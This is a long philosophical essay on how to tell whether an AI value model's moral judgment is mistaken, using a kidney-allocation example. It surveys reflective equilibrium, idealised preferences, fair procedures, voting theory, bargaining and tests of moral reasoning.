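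Two careful people can also reach different conclusions. Scanlon advises looking for the source of the disagreement by asking whether they started from different judgments, considered different principles or made different revisions. Suppose that Omar, another rater, still votes for A. If he never considered the climber, the tester can ask him to, and he may change his vote. If he has considered everything Ruth has and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning, Scanlon would accept that both views may be equally justified. In that case, a model that agrees with either of them has made no identifiable error.

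Even one person's equilibrium may depend on how the cases were presented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of questions affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders answer that psychology is one of the background theories, so people who know about order effects can correct for them. A tester could help by showing half the raters the climber before the drinker and the other half the drinker first. If the two halves settle on different rules, the raters' reflective judgment on this point is not firm enough to show that the model is wrong.

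Critics find such replies exasperating, because defenders absorb every objection into the method. Peter Singer called the wide version close to vacuous. Scanlon concedes much of this, but points out that the method does bar anyone from declaring a class of judgments justified, or leaving one out, before the process starts. For value models, this means a company may not treat its own list of principles as settled and count every rater who disagrees with it as mistaken.

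### What a better-informed self would want

A person's judgments after reflection are limited by how well she can reflect. Philosophers who appeal to idealised preferences ask instead what she would want if she were better placed to judge, even if she never reaches that position. People who train AI have a practical reason to ask this too. Dale and Saad warn in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

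Peter Railton set out a well-known version in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An improved Lonnie, who knows all about his body and reasons without error, would want the actual Lonnie to drink water. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good depends on what this improved self would want him to want in his actual situation.

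The phrase "in his actual situation" matters because people should not always do what their improved selves would do. Michael Smith describes a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A perfectly rational version of him would shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player will hit his opponent with the racket if he goes near him, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court. Smith thinks moral reasons depend on convergence, meaning that all fully rational people would want the same thing for someone in a given situation. He accepts that without convergence, there are no moral reasons of the kind people suppose.

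In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to a hypothetical, very powerful AI. He described Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI predict what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wanted to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky also wrote that this forecast could fail to guide the AI if a person's improved wishes were unpredictable, contradicted one another, or lay so far from her present views that nobody could explain them to her.

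### Two improved Ruths

David Sobel objected in 1994 that a fully informed self may not be possible. To compare two lives fairly, such a self would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives feel as they do because the person knows nothing else. Someone who has already lived in ten cultures cannot experience an Amish life as a person who never left it would. Forgetting the other lives would remove that obstacle but make comparison impossible, and once the memories returned, they might alter how each life seemed. Dialysis raises the same difficulty. Part of what A has endured is six years of not knowing whether a kidney would come, and an adviser who knows the outcome cannot feel that uncertainty.

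One answer is to require less than full information. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, not what every possible life feels like. But someone then has to decide which information is relevant, and that decision can determine who gets the kidney.

Suppose there are two improved versions of Ruth. Both know every fact about the patients, and both add the years of life gained to w times the years already spent on dialysis, where w is a weight. Cool Ruth reasons without emotion and sets w to 1. Vivid Ruth, who has sat with patients through the treatment and imagines each year of it clearly, sets w to 2.

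| | Years gained | Years on dialysis | Cool Ruth (w = 1) | Vivid Ruth (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 12 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Patient B | 20 | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Recipient | | | B | A |

The order changes when w passes 1.6. More facts won't settle the disagreement, because both Ruths have all of them. Cool Ruth thinks Vivid Ruth is carried away by what she has seen, and Vivid Ruth thinks Cool Ruth knows the word "dialysis" without grasping what it means. Whether the model that scores B higher is right depends on which Ruth is the standard. A hospital that chose the method of improvement after seeing the scores could justify approving almost any model it liked.

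Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, makes this objection in general terms. He examines the view that things are valuable for a person *because* an idealised version of that person would value them. On that view, no independent truth distinguishes a good idealisation from a bad one. We can find the best judge of the time by checking answers against the actual time, but we can't find the best version of Ruth by checking answers against her actual values, because those are supposed to be whatever the best version reports. If people carried a written list of their values inside them, we could improve everything else about them and keep the list. Carlsmith assumes they do not, and the planner–reward result suggests that such a list would be hard to recover from behaviour.

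Carlsmith suspects that part of the appeal of idealisation comes from easy cases. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. Alfred has made a factual mistake about how to get what he wants, and nobody minds correcting that. Most of Carlsmith's other cases are different. Harriet, for example, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. If we say that the wish is the real Harriet and the desire is a fault, we are taking sides between two parts of her.

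Ruth has less reason to trust an idealisation the more powerful it is. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. The being can only explain the appeal by saying that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It might have seen something precious, or its values might just have become alien to his.

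A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If reading it is part of becoming well informed, an altruist's "true" values are egoistic, and she would agree after reading it. Carlsmith considers a rule that influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This would count against a persuader who can argue any side equally well. But people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, wherever they grow up, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

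If we let Ruth choose the method of improvement, her present self may have no clear view, or may choose badly for the same reasons that made improvement seem necessary. Letting an improved Ruth choose is circular, since Cool Ruth and Vivid Ruth may well each recommend the method that produced them.

Defenders can reply that they would correct only mistakes about means, such as Alfred's, which is relatively uncontroversial. They can also proceed in small steps, giving Ruth a good night's sleep and a week to think before asking her what would help next, so that she approves each change before it happens. This seems sensible for the first few steps, though small steps can still lead different people to different judgments. Or, as Yudkowsky proposed, they can rely only on verdicts that different people's improved wishes share. If patient C would gain 22 years and has waited seven, both Ruths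 put C first, and a model that puts C last is wrong by either standard. But this approach can't settle how to rank A and B, the pair that caused the dispute.

Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers but must decide how much authority to give them. A hospital could apply this by publishing what raters choose at first, after a night's sleep, and after a visit to a dialysis ward, and stating before testing which of these the model must match. Choosing the standard would still be a value judgment, but patients would know who had made it.

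### How people want others to understand them

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner gives up the search for a neutral way to infer people's values and relies instead on their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how a system should infer those values. For example, if Ruth does not want answers from the end of a tiring session to count, a model that counts them infers her values incorrectly, however well it predicts her votes.

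Steiner admits that this is circular, since learning Ruth's meta-preferences already takes some model of her. Different starting models can each infer wishes that support their own method. Ruth says that her late answers should not count, so a model that relies on what people say would drop them. But she kept clicking until the session ended, so a model that relies only on what people do would infer that she is happy for those answers to count.

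Steiner accepts the circle because he does not believe that true values exist outside it. If they did, we could test the system's starting assumptions against them. Since he thinks they don't, he says it is fine for people to want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, with no deeper justification. His standard is also looser, because a system can arrive at any of the many sets of values that people could reasonably accept as theirs, rather than one exact set.

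This is more persuasive than it sounds, since friends learn how to take each other's jokes in a similarly circular way. But the two models of Ruth show that a system's starting assumptions can determine its conclusions. A tester could start the same system from several reasonable assumptions and see whether the results agree. If they don't, Ruth should be able to object to the starting assumptions in words that the system cannot dismiss as more clicking.

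Current training gives her little opportunity to do this. Raters mostly compare finished answers, and Steiner worries that a system trained on people's evaluations might never learn the kind of reasoning they want from it. The problems he lists as unsolved include how to elicit people's higher-order preferences from a model of those people, and how to turn those preferences into changes in the learning procedure. For now, his criterion is easier to use for criticising a method than for building one.

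### Weighing past and future selves

Improved selves are imaginary, but Ruth also has past and future selves who may disagree with her. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change over time should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value.

Suppose Ruth is considering whether to give one of her kidneys to a stranger. At 20 she was determined to do it, but today she would rather not. She expects to be proud later if she donates, and to feel mostly fine if she doesn't.

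| Ruth's self | Weight | Value of donating | Value of keeping the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Present | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Future | 0.3 | 7 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 5.7 | 4.9 |

With these weights, Ruth should donate, so an assistant that recommended donating would satisfy Pettigrew's standard even though her present self prefers not to donate. If she instead gave her present self a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, donating would score 4.7 and keeping the kidney 5.5, so that recommendation would be wrong.

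Pettigrew does not think rationality dictates one set of weights. He argues that past selves can have a claim on us when we benefit from their sacrifices, and that selves can deserve more weight when we have more in common with them. The second idea offers some protection against manipulation. A system could raise the score of almost any plan by turning Ruth into someone who is easily pleased, but that future self would have little in common with her and so would count for less.

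The method also requires putting all the selves' values on one scale, and it is hard to know whether an 8 from Ruth at 20 means the same as an 8 from Ruth at 50. Its advantage over idealisation is that some of the evidence is real, since testers can look up what Ruth said ten years ago and ask her again in ten years. Somebody must still choose and defend the weights, which is a value judgment, like the choice between Cool Ruth and Vivid Ruth.

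### When reflection leaves several good answers

Reflection may rule out bad options without choosing among the good ones. Steiner illustrates this with a parable about friends planning the optimal meal. One designs a 30-course modernist dinner, and another proposes a big bowl of beef stew. You can tell that either would be better than cold pizza, but you can't tell which of the two is better, and your preference shifts with your mood and how someone phrases the question. You call your mother, who thinks about it and suggests the 30 courses, and you go and have a wonderful time.

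Steiner says that if you rang her afterwards to ask how she had worked out what you really wanted, you would have misunderstood what happened. She had used what she knew of you to make an ordinary choice, which could have gone the other way, and she was somebody whose choice you and your friends could accept.

Even if two copies of you had eaten the two meals, comparing them might not have shown which meal was better for you. One copy might have been happier during dinner and the other more content the next morning, and you may have no settled view about how to weigh these. You could have tossed a coin to choose dinner, but that works less well when a system has to find the options as well as choose between them, and when the options are too complicated for people to check in full. People then have to trust the system's judgment about what was worth considering.

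If raters, after reflection, rank A and B equally, and both well above a third patient whose body would reject the kidney, then a model that picks the third patient has made a mistake. If it picks B over A, that choice is not a discovery that B is the right answer, and its makers should not present it as one. To settle such a tie, the model needs authority that people accept. Steiner regards a good record on easier problems as necessary for that authority but not sufficient, and he does not think persuasiveness earns it. The model's position also differs from the mother's, because her child had asked her to choose, whereas patient A never asked the model to and is denied the kidney by its choice.

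In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic uses words such as "good" and "ethical" with their ordinary meaning, and with whatever status the correct account of ethics gives them. If they refer to a universal ethical truth, or to some privileged area of human consensus, Anthropic wants Claude to aim for that. It says the situation is probably more complicated, since ethics might depend on culture or lack determinate answers, and does not try to resolve this.

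The conditional wording lets realists and anti-realists accept the same document. It also means that nobody can check Claude's verdict about a kidney against the target, because Anthropic has not said which target it is. The constitution's more practical guidance is that Claude's ethics should stay grounded in values and forms of reflection that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would endorse. Where those strands conflict, Claude should emphasise the ones concerned with cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people can accept. For Ruth and Omar, that would mean looking for an allocation rule both could accept, even if they never agree about A and B.

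## Can a fair procedure serve as the standard?

Ruth and Omar may never agree about patients A and B, but they might still agree on a way to choose between the patients. Testers could then judge the model without deciding whose moral view is better. The model's preference for B would be wrong if it broke a rule that a fair procedure had produced, whatever Ruth or Omar thought of B.

### Agreement without a shared morality

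Gabriel argues that the main task in aligning AI is to find principles widely considered fair, which doesn't require identifying the true moral theory. He borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. Ruth and Omar might both accept that time on the waiting list should count, Ruth because she considers waiting a hardship and Omar because he believes in taking turns.

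Human rights might provide such a consensus, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. But Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed, which have wide support, settle few questions, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind helps much in deciding which of two patients with the same right to treatment should get the only available kidney.

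Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues, which found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed over what these words meant and how to apply them. Private companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

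Gabriel next suggests Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tried this in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their position more often chose principles that favour the worst-off than people who did, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to greater concern for fairness, not to politics or attitudes to risk.

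People behind the veil need not make that choice, however. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being A, who would gain 12 years from the kidney, or B, who would gain 20. If she wants the most years on average, she gives it to B, for an average gain of 10 years instead of 6. If she wants to protect whoever is worse off, she may give it to A, who has already spent six years on dialysis. *Justice After Identity* attributes the general point to the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that people who have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility will choose utilitarianism over Rawls's priority for the worst-off. Experimenters also cannot make participants forget their own lives, so a wealthy participant still reasons with a lifetime's experience of wealth.

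In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling develop the fair-process view into an account of what alignment should aim at. They reject two common targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both are incomplete, as the kidney case shows, because a system can be honest and harmless and still have no basis for choosing between A and B. They also think both targets neglect the need to justify a system to the people its actions affect. They propose aiming instead at the principles that fair processes produce. By this standard, a preference for B is incorrect if it departs from those principles, even if the hospital that bought the model is happy with it.

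Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims, which leaves open how to treat claims of different strengths. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A hospital with one kidney could do this by dividing the chances of getting it. If years gained were the only measure of a claim, A would have 12 chances in 32, or 37.5%, and B would have 62.5%. A model that gave the kidney to B every time would then be wrong, even though B's claim is stronger.

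### When majorities run in a circle

Voting seems a simpler way to settle the matter. Suppose a hospital is considering three rules for allocating kidneys. Rule X favours the patient who has waited longest, Y favours the one who would gain the most years of life, and Z is a lottery. The raters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
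| One | X (waiting) | Y (years) | Z (lottery) |
| Two | Y (years) | Z (lottery) | X (waiting) |
| Three | Z (lottery) | X (waiting) | Y (years) |

Groups one and three prefer X to Y, groups one and two prefer Y to Z, and groups two and three prefer Z to X. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two thirds of the raters prefer one specific alternative to it. A majority against the model's choice is therefore not enough to show that the choice was wrong.

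A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this circle. When raters compare every pair equally often, the order of its scores depends on how many comparisons each option wins in total. Each rule here wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. All three rules therefore get the same score, and the model predicts 50% on every pair when the true figure is 67%. Its average penalty is 0.69, against 0.64 for a model that could predict each pair separately, and more votes in the same proportions would not reduce it. Every rater has a definite ranking, so the equal scores do not mean that the public is indifferent.

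Pooling can also reverse a majority. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 raters rank the rules X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each alternative, but X wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and Y wins 140, because all 100 raters prefer Y to Z. The best-fitting model therefore scores Y highest and predicts that about 58% of people prefer Y to X, when only 40% do. This error occurs even though every label is correct and the model isn't missing any information about the rules.

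*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof by other researchers that training a reward model on the pooled choices of many raters is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting system in which an option earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Some people would defend the result in this example, because Y is nobody's last choice and X is the last choice of 40 people. Others would say that the 60% should get what they want. The 58% is false as a forecast, but whether the hospital should adopt Y depends on which voting rule is fair. The developers may not realise that they already picked a rule when they trained the model on pooled choices.

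No voting rule avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

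Majority voting on pairs meets all three conditions, but it produced a circular ranking. The pooled scores always give a consistent ranking, but they break the second condition. If the hospital had never mentioned the lottery, the model would have predicted 60% for X over Y. Adding the lottery, which almost nobody wanted, put Y ahead.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. This seems right, because a developer who trains on pooled comparisons has answered these questions anyway. Arrow's theorem leaves plenty of room to choose well, since voting methods differ in which of its conditions they violate and how often. But the theorem does mean that a tester has to name the voting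 rule before saying that the model got the public's ranking wrong.

### Standards for a particular job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding up preferences is the right goal. They imagine a company asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. The total may measure enjoyment well, but it leaves out what the same users think about the law and the interests of writers.

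Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, which the people with a stake in each role would negotiate and agree on. Raters already do something like this when they judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, because they are applying a standard rather than reporting a personal wish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good general assistant would not claim certainty about what a person values, would let the person choose between options that are hard to compare, and might refuse to harm other people.

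On this view, a model's preference is incorrect when it breaks the agreed standard for its job, so the same preference can be right in one system and wrong in another. If patient A's sister asks a chatbot to help her write to the hospital, it should help her make the best honest case for A, but a model that allocates kidneys should give their relationship no weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide the content of these standards. People should find it easier to agree on standards for one role than on all of morality, but agreement may still be hard for a role as divisive as allocating organs. Ruth and Omar could agree that an allocator should be impartial and still disagree about how much a year on dialysis should count.

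### The bargain people would have made

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give a more exact target. Contractualism, as they use the term, is the view that people with different aims should do what they would agree to under suitable bargaining conditions. The agreement must leave each person better off than their best alternative, and must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. One way to define the ideal agreement is the solution that the mathematician John Nash gave for bargaining problems. For each arrangement x, multiply together everyone's gain over what they would have without a deal:

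Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

The correct arrangement is the one with the largest product of the parties' gains, and a model that ranks another higher is mistaken. Suppose two hospitals are planning to share a surgical team. One plan gives them gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them gains of 4 each. The first plan has the larger total, 10 against 8, but its product is 9 and the second plan's is 16. A model that ranked the first plan higher would be wrong by this standard, though it would be right if the standard were the sum of the gains.

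With one kidney, the product is zero whichever patient gets it, because the other gains nothing. The product therefore can't be used to choose between them. A lottery that gives both patients a chance makes the product positive. If A's chance is p, the product is 12p × 20(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The 12 and the 20 don't affect this. Nash's solution therefore recommends a fair coin, while Broome's principle gives B a 62.5% chance, so two reasonable accounts of fairness disagree about this case.

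Nobody can work out an ideal bargain for every decision. Levine and colleagues therefore want an AI system to choose among less demanding methods, such as following a rule that came out of earlier agreements, simulating a negotiation, or asking the people concerned. The system should pick the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the value of the resources it uses. For example, suppose following a rule is expected to yield 12 and use resources worth 1, while simulating a negotiation is expected to yield 18 and use resources worth 4. The system should simulate the negotiation, because its net benefit is 14 and the rule's is 11. If the negotiation were expected to yield only 13, its net benefit would be 9, and the system should follow the rule.

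The system can also use this to decide when to break a rule. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an officer unaware of this would enforce the ban, but a system that knew of the agreement and understood the rule's purpose could justify an exception.

The researchers tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, cannot be reached. Following the usual rule gave the best result in half of the cases, while in the other half everyone would benefit if the agent broke it. Models told to rely on rules did well on the first half and poorly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation had nearly perfect accuracy on both, but their answers were the longest and so the most expensive. When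 models could choose a method, accuracy stayed high and the cost fell between the other two.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with answers written by Levine and colleagues, who also designed the hard cases so that simulating a bargain would lead to those answers. The experiment shows that language models can follow the method when told to, but it did not test whether the owner of a real file would accept the result.

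*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) connects this problem to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished justifications worked out alone from those given to the people affected, who can respond. A system that anticipates their objections meets only a weak version of his standard, which requires an actual conversation. The paper also cites Flechtner (2026), who found that language models' simulations still fall short on deliberation and representation when the question is ethically contested. The simulated citizen assembly that Mazeika and colleagues used as a training target may have the same shortcomings. A simulated bargain could still be useful as a draft that the real parties accept or reject.

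### Settling a trade-off that has no true answer

Nash's product works even if the hospitals measure their gains on different scales. If one hospital used units ten times smaller, every product would be ten times larger and the ranking of plans would stay the same. But adding up benefits, or deciding who has more at stake, requires a common scale. The problem of finding one also arose when Ruth at 20 and Ruth at 50 each gave a number to donating a kidney, and it is harder between two people.

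In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms accept that no fact determines the right exchange rate between one person's scale and another's. They describe how people could still settle on a rate by convention, and that convention might have turned out differently.

Suppose Maya and Tom both want the morning slot at a dialysis clinic. Each estimates how much the slot matters to Maya and to Tom, measured as the difference between that person's best and worst outcomes. Dividing Maya's difference by Tom's gives a trade-off constant.

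1. Maya thinks the slot is worth 6 to her and 4 to Tom, so her constant is 6/4 = 1.5. Tom thinks it is worth 5 to Maya and 10 to him, so his constant is 5/10 = 0.5.
2. The constants lie on opposite sides of 1, so each of them believes that they have more at stake than the other.
3. They talk, and take turns to give ground. Maya multiplies her constant by 0.8, which brings it to 1.2. Tom multiplies his by 1.6, which brings it to 0.8.
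4. Maya comes down to 0.9 and Tom goes up to 0.9. They now agree that the slot matters slightly more to Tom, and he gets it.

If Tom had conceded more, they might have agreed on 1.1, and Maya would have got the slot. On this account, neither result would have been a mistake. A model that gave Maya the slot before the conversation could not have been wrong about who needed it more, because there was no fact about that. After the conversation, the same choice goes against what they agreed.

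The account explains how a group could have a definite standard without anyone discovering it. But it also rewards stubbornness, because if Tom had refused to move at all, any agreement would have been at 0.5, where he started. The result also depends on both starting points, and Tom may have started low because he knows little about Maya's life. A convention like this seems a good standard only if the conversation that produced it was fair, and the trade-off constants do not measure fairness.

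### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to draft a constitution for a chatbot from public input. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how the chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic built the constitution from statements with broad support and trained a model on it. Roughly half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written itself.

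Some of the public's proposals contradicted one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that one proposal was for AI to accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that nobody should train AI on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). A person could hold both views, but a model trained on both would have to infer where each applies. The paper also warns that unmoderated exercises need better ways to distinguish bad-faith submissions from legitimate minority views. A rule that keeps only widely supported statements would remove both kinds of submission.

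OpenAI took a different approach in its 2025 collective alignment work. It already had a Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contested questions, then compared their judgments with what the Model Spec implied. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and it adopted some, but not all, of the changes their disagreements suggested.

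Both exercises gave the public real influence over what counts as a model's mistake. A random sample of 1,000 people can also estimate the size of a national majority to within about three percentage points. But it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the public, too few to show what that group thinks. Patients waiting for a kidney could easily be such a group. The companies also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the exercises were closer to consultation than to a binding vote.

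MINT Research's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025) summarises a broader criticism by Schuster and Kilov. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail where people reasonably disagree about morality, because none of them gives enough reason to believe that a controversial output is correct or makes that output politically legitimate. Gabriel's distinction between justification and legitimacy helps to explain the charge about legitimacy. A principle may have good arguments behind it without anyone having endorsed it, and he thinks that systems operating on a national or international scale may need the endorsement as well.

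### Who decides how to decide

Whoever designs a procedure can often determine its result. In the example with three groups, the person who sets the order of the votes chooses the rule, even though every vote is honest. Suppose the hospital holds a vote between two rules, then a second vote between the winner and the remaining rule. If it starts with X against Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y against Z, the final winner is X, and if it starts with Z against X, the final winner is Y.

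People could vote on the agenda, but then somebody would have to set the agenda for that vote. Gabriel acknowledges this risk of regress and, following the economist Amartya Sen, treats the design of such procedures as an art in which no system is perfect. Real institutions stop the regress somewhere, usually at a constitution or custom that most people accept for now. As with the choice between Cool Ruth and Vivid Ruth, the developer could at least name the procedure before seeing its results, and check whether another order of votes would reverse the verdict.

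Bargaining has a similar problem, because the result depends on what each side would have without a deal. Suppose two hospitals must divide ten hours of a surgeon's time, and each hour is worth the same to both. If neither has an alternative, Nash's solution gives them five hours each. If one could hire four hours elsewhere, but only by giving up the deal, that advantage raises its share to seven hours and leaves the other with three. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest modifying resource-rational contractualism to centre on impartial deliberation. That would make it easier to ignore such advantages, but the parties would then have to agree on which ones are unfair.

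A procedure can exclude some of the people it affects. *Justice After Identity* reports the philosopher Charles Mills's argument that the real social contract has often been a racial contract, which organised domination instead of cooperation among equals. A slaveholding society could follow its own voting rules perfectly while barring enslaved people from voting. Defenders of fair procedure can reasonably answer that such a vote was not fair, so a model that favoured abolition would not have broken any standard they accept.

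Their answer is weaker if everybody votes. Suppose that enslaved people are a fifth of the population, all of them vote for abolition, and they lose. *Justice After Identity* makes the general point that a population's strong support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. Whether a fair procedure can approve a wrong result depends on what the procedure is for. Under a distinction Rawls drew, a fair trial can convict an innocent person because guilt does not depend on the verdict, whereas a fair lottery cannot pick the wrong winner because only the draw makes anybody the winner.

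Kidney allocation raises both kinds of question. Whether a patient's body will reject the kidney is like guilt, because no vote can change the answer. How to weigh a year of waiting against a year of life may be more like the lottery, at least if several answers remain acceptable after reflection. In that case, a fair procedure can settle the question, and a model that departs from its result is wrong for that reason alone.

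Slavery does not seem to be the same kind of case as the lottery. A defender could add basic rights that no vote may remove, as many constitutions do, and the model would then be right to favour abolition however people voted. But those rights need a justification other than winning the vote. Gabriel wants the process itself to allow for widespread moral error, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. A procedure can allow for such error by letting people reopen its decisions, though the enslaved fifth would still have to wait for the others to change their minds.

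## Can a model be judged by its reasons and its consistency?

Ruth and Omar disagree about which patient should get the kidney, but both would object if the model's explanation relied on B's extra years of life and its next decision gave years of life no weight. They would also object if rewording the question changed the model's choice. A tester can look for these faults without knowing who should get the kidney. We similarly expect courts to explain their rulings and treat like cases alike, even when people disagree about the right ruling.

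### What a learned reward leaves out

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) doubted that inverse reinforcement learning alone could meet this demand. People judge an action partly by the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norms it follows and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A reward function inferred from behaviour contains only numbers. If A's sister asks why B got the kidney, the hospital can tell her that B scored 0.40 higher. It can also rerun the model with different details to see what would have changed the result. But it can't show her a rule that she could challenge as unfair or misapplied.

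Behaviour also doesn't always reveal the norm behind it. One person who sees a patient in pain calls a nurse, and another holds the patient's hand. Both follow the norm of attending to people in pain, but a system that learns only from their actions has two different behaviours to copy.

A learned value model may also copy wrongdoing. Arnold and colleagues imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. Buying it gives a net reward of 30. Stealing it gives 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the agent is caught, so stealing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A system that learns from this agent will learn to shoplift. The reward function includes a penalty for getting caught but no rule against stealing.

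Arnold and colleagues also sketch a proof that the usual kind of reward function cannot represent some norms. Suppose a hospital alternates between two rules, giving one kidney to the patient who has waited longest and the next to the patient who would gain the most years of life. Suppose too that it repeatedly has to choose between patients like A and B.

1. The model receives only the details of the two current patients, so the choice between A and B looks the same every time.
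2. For any reward function that depends only on the current situation and action, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation does at least as well as any other.
3. Always choosing A breaks the hospital's rule every second time, and so does always choosing B. Choosing at random breaks it half the time on average.

No reward function of this kind can therefore teach the model to alternate. Engineers could fix the example by telling the model which rule applied last. Arnold and colleagues reply that someone must already know the norm to choose which part of the history to add. If engineers add the whole history, no situation occurs twice, which Arnold and colleagues think makes it impractical to learn from one situation to the next. That last objection now looks weak, because language models generalise between long texts that never repeat. But a model that reads the whole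 history still doesn't give the hospital a rule it can inspect and correct.

They propose a hybrid in which people write the norms down in logic, and the system maximises its learned reward only among the actions that satisfy those norms as far as possible. A hospital could write a rule that nobody whose body would reject the kidney may receive it, and use the learned scores to rank everyone else. A's sister could then contest the written rule. But the hybrid works best where people already agree on a rule, and the choice between A and B would still depend on the learned scores.

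### A right answer from the wrong process

Language models will give reasons for anything, which only appears to solve the problem of missing reasons. In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that a model can perform well without understanding. The article gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a task where we would need to know whether a model understands or only performs well.

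Haas and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* explains that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. Suppose a model picks patient B and cites the 20 years of life. It may have weighed the years, repeated the answer to a similar case in its training data, or picked whichever patient the question described second. All three processes give the same answer, and only changing the question could distinguish them.

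Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are new to the models, with some details that should affect the answer and others that should not, so that testers can vary both. For example, a lie to your spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

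Researchers disagree about how far current models fall short. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, which may not be enough for real use. Machidon and colleagues' finding that people and models reach the same verdicts on different grounds supports this objection. Zhu and Lazar's later paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), is more optimistic. It revisited dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should contain. Free-form answers from three leading models had scored only 68% to 72% against these lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves, as the philosophers had done, the models' lists captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content.

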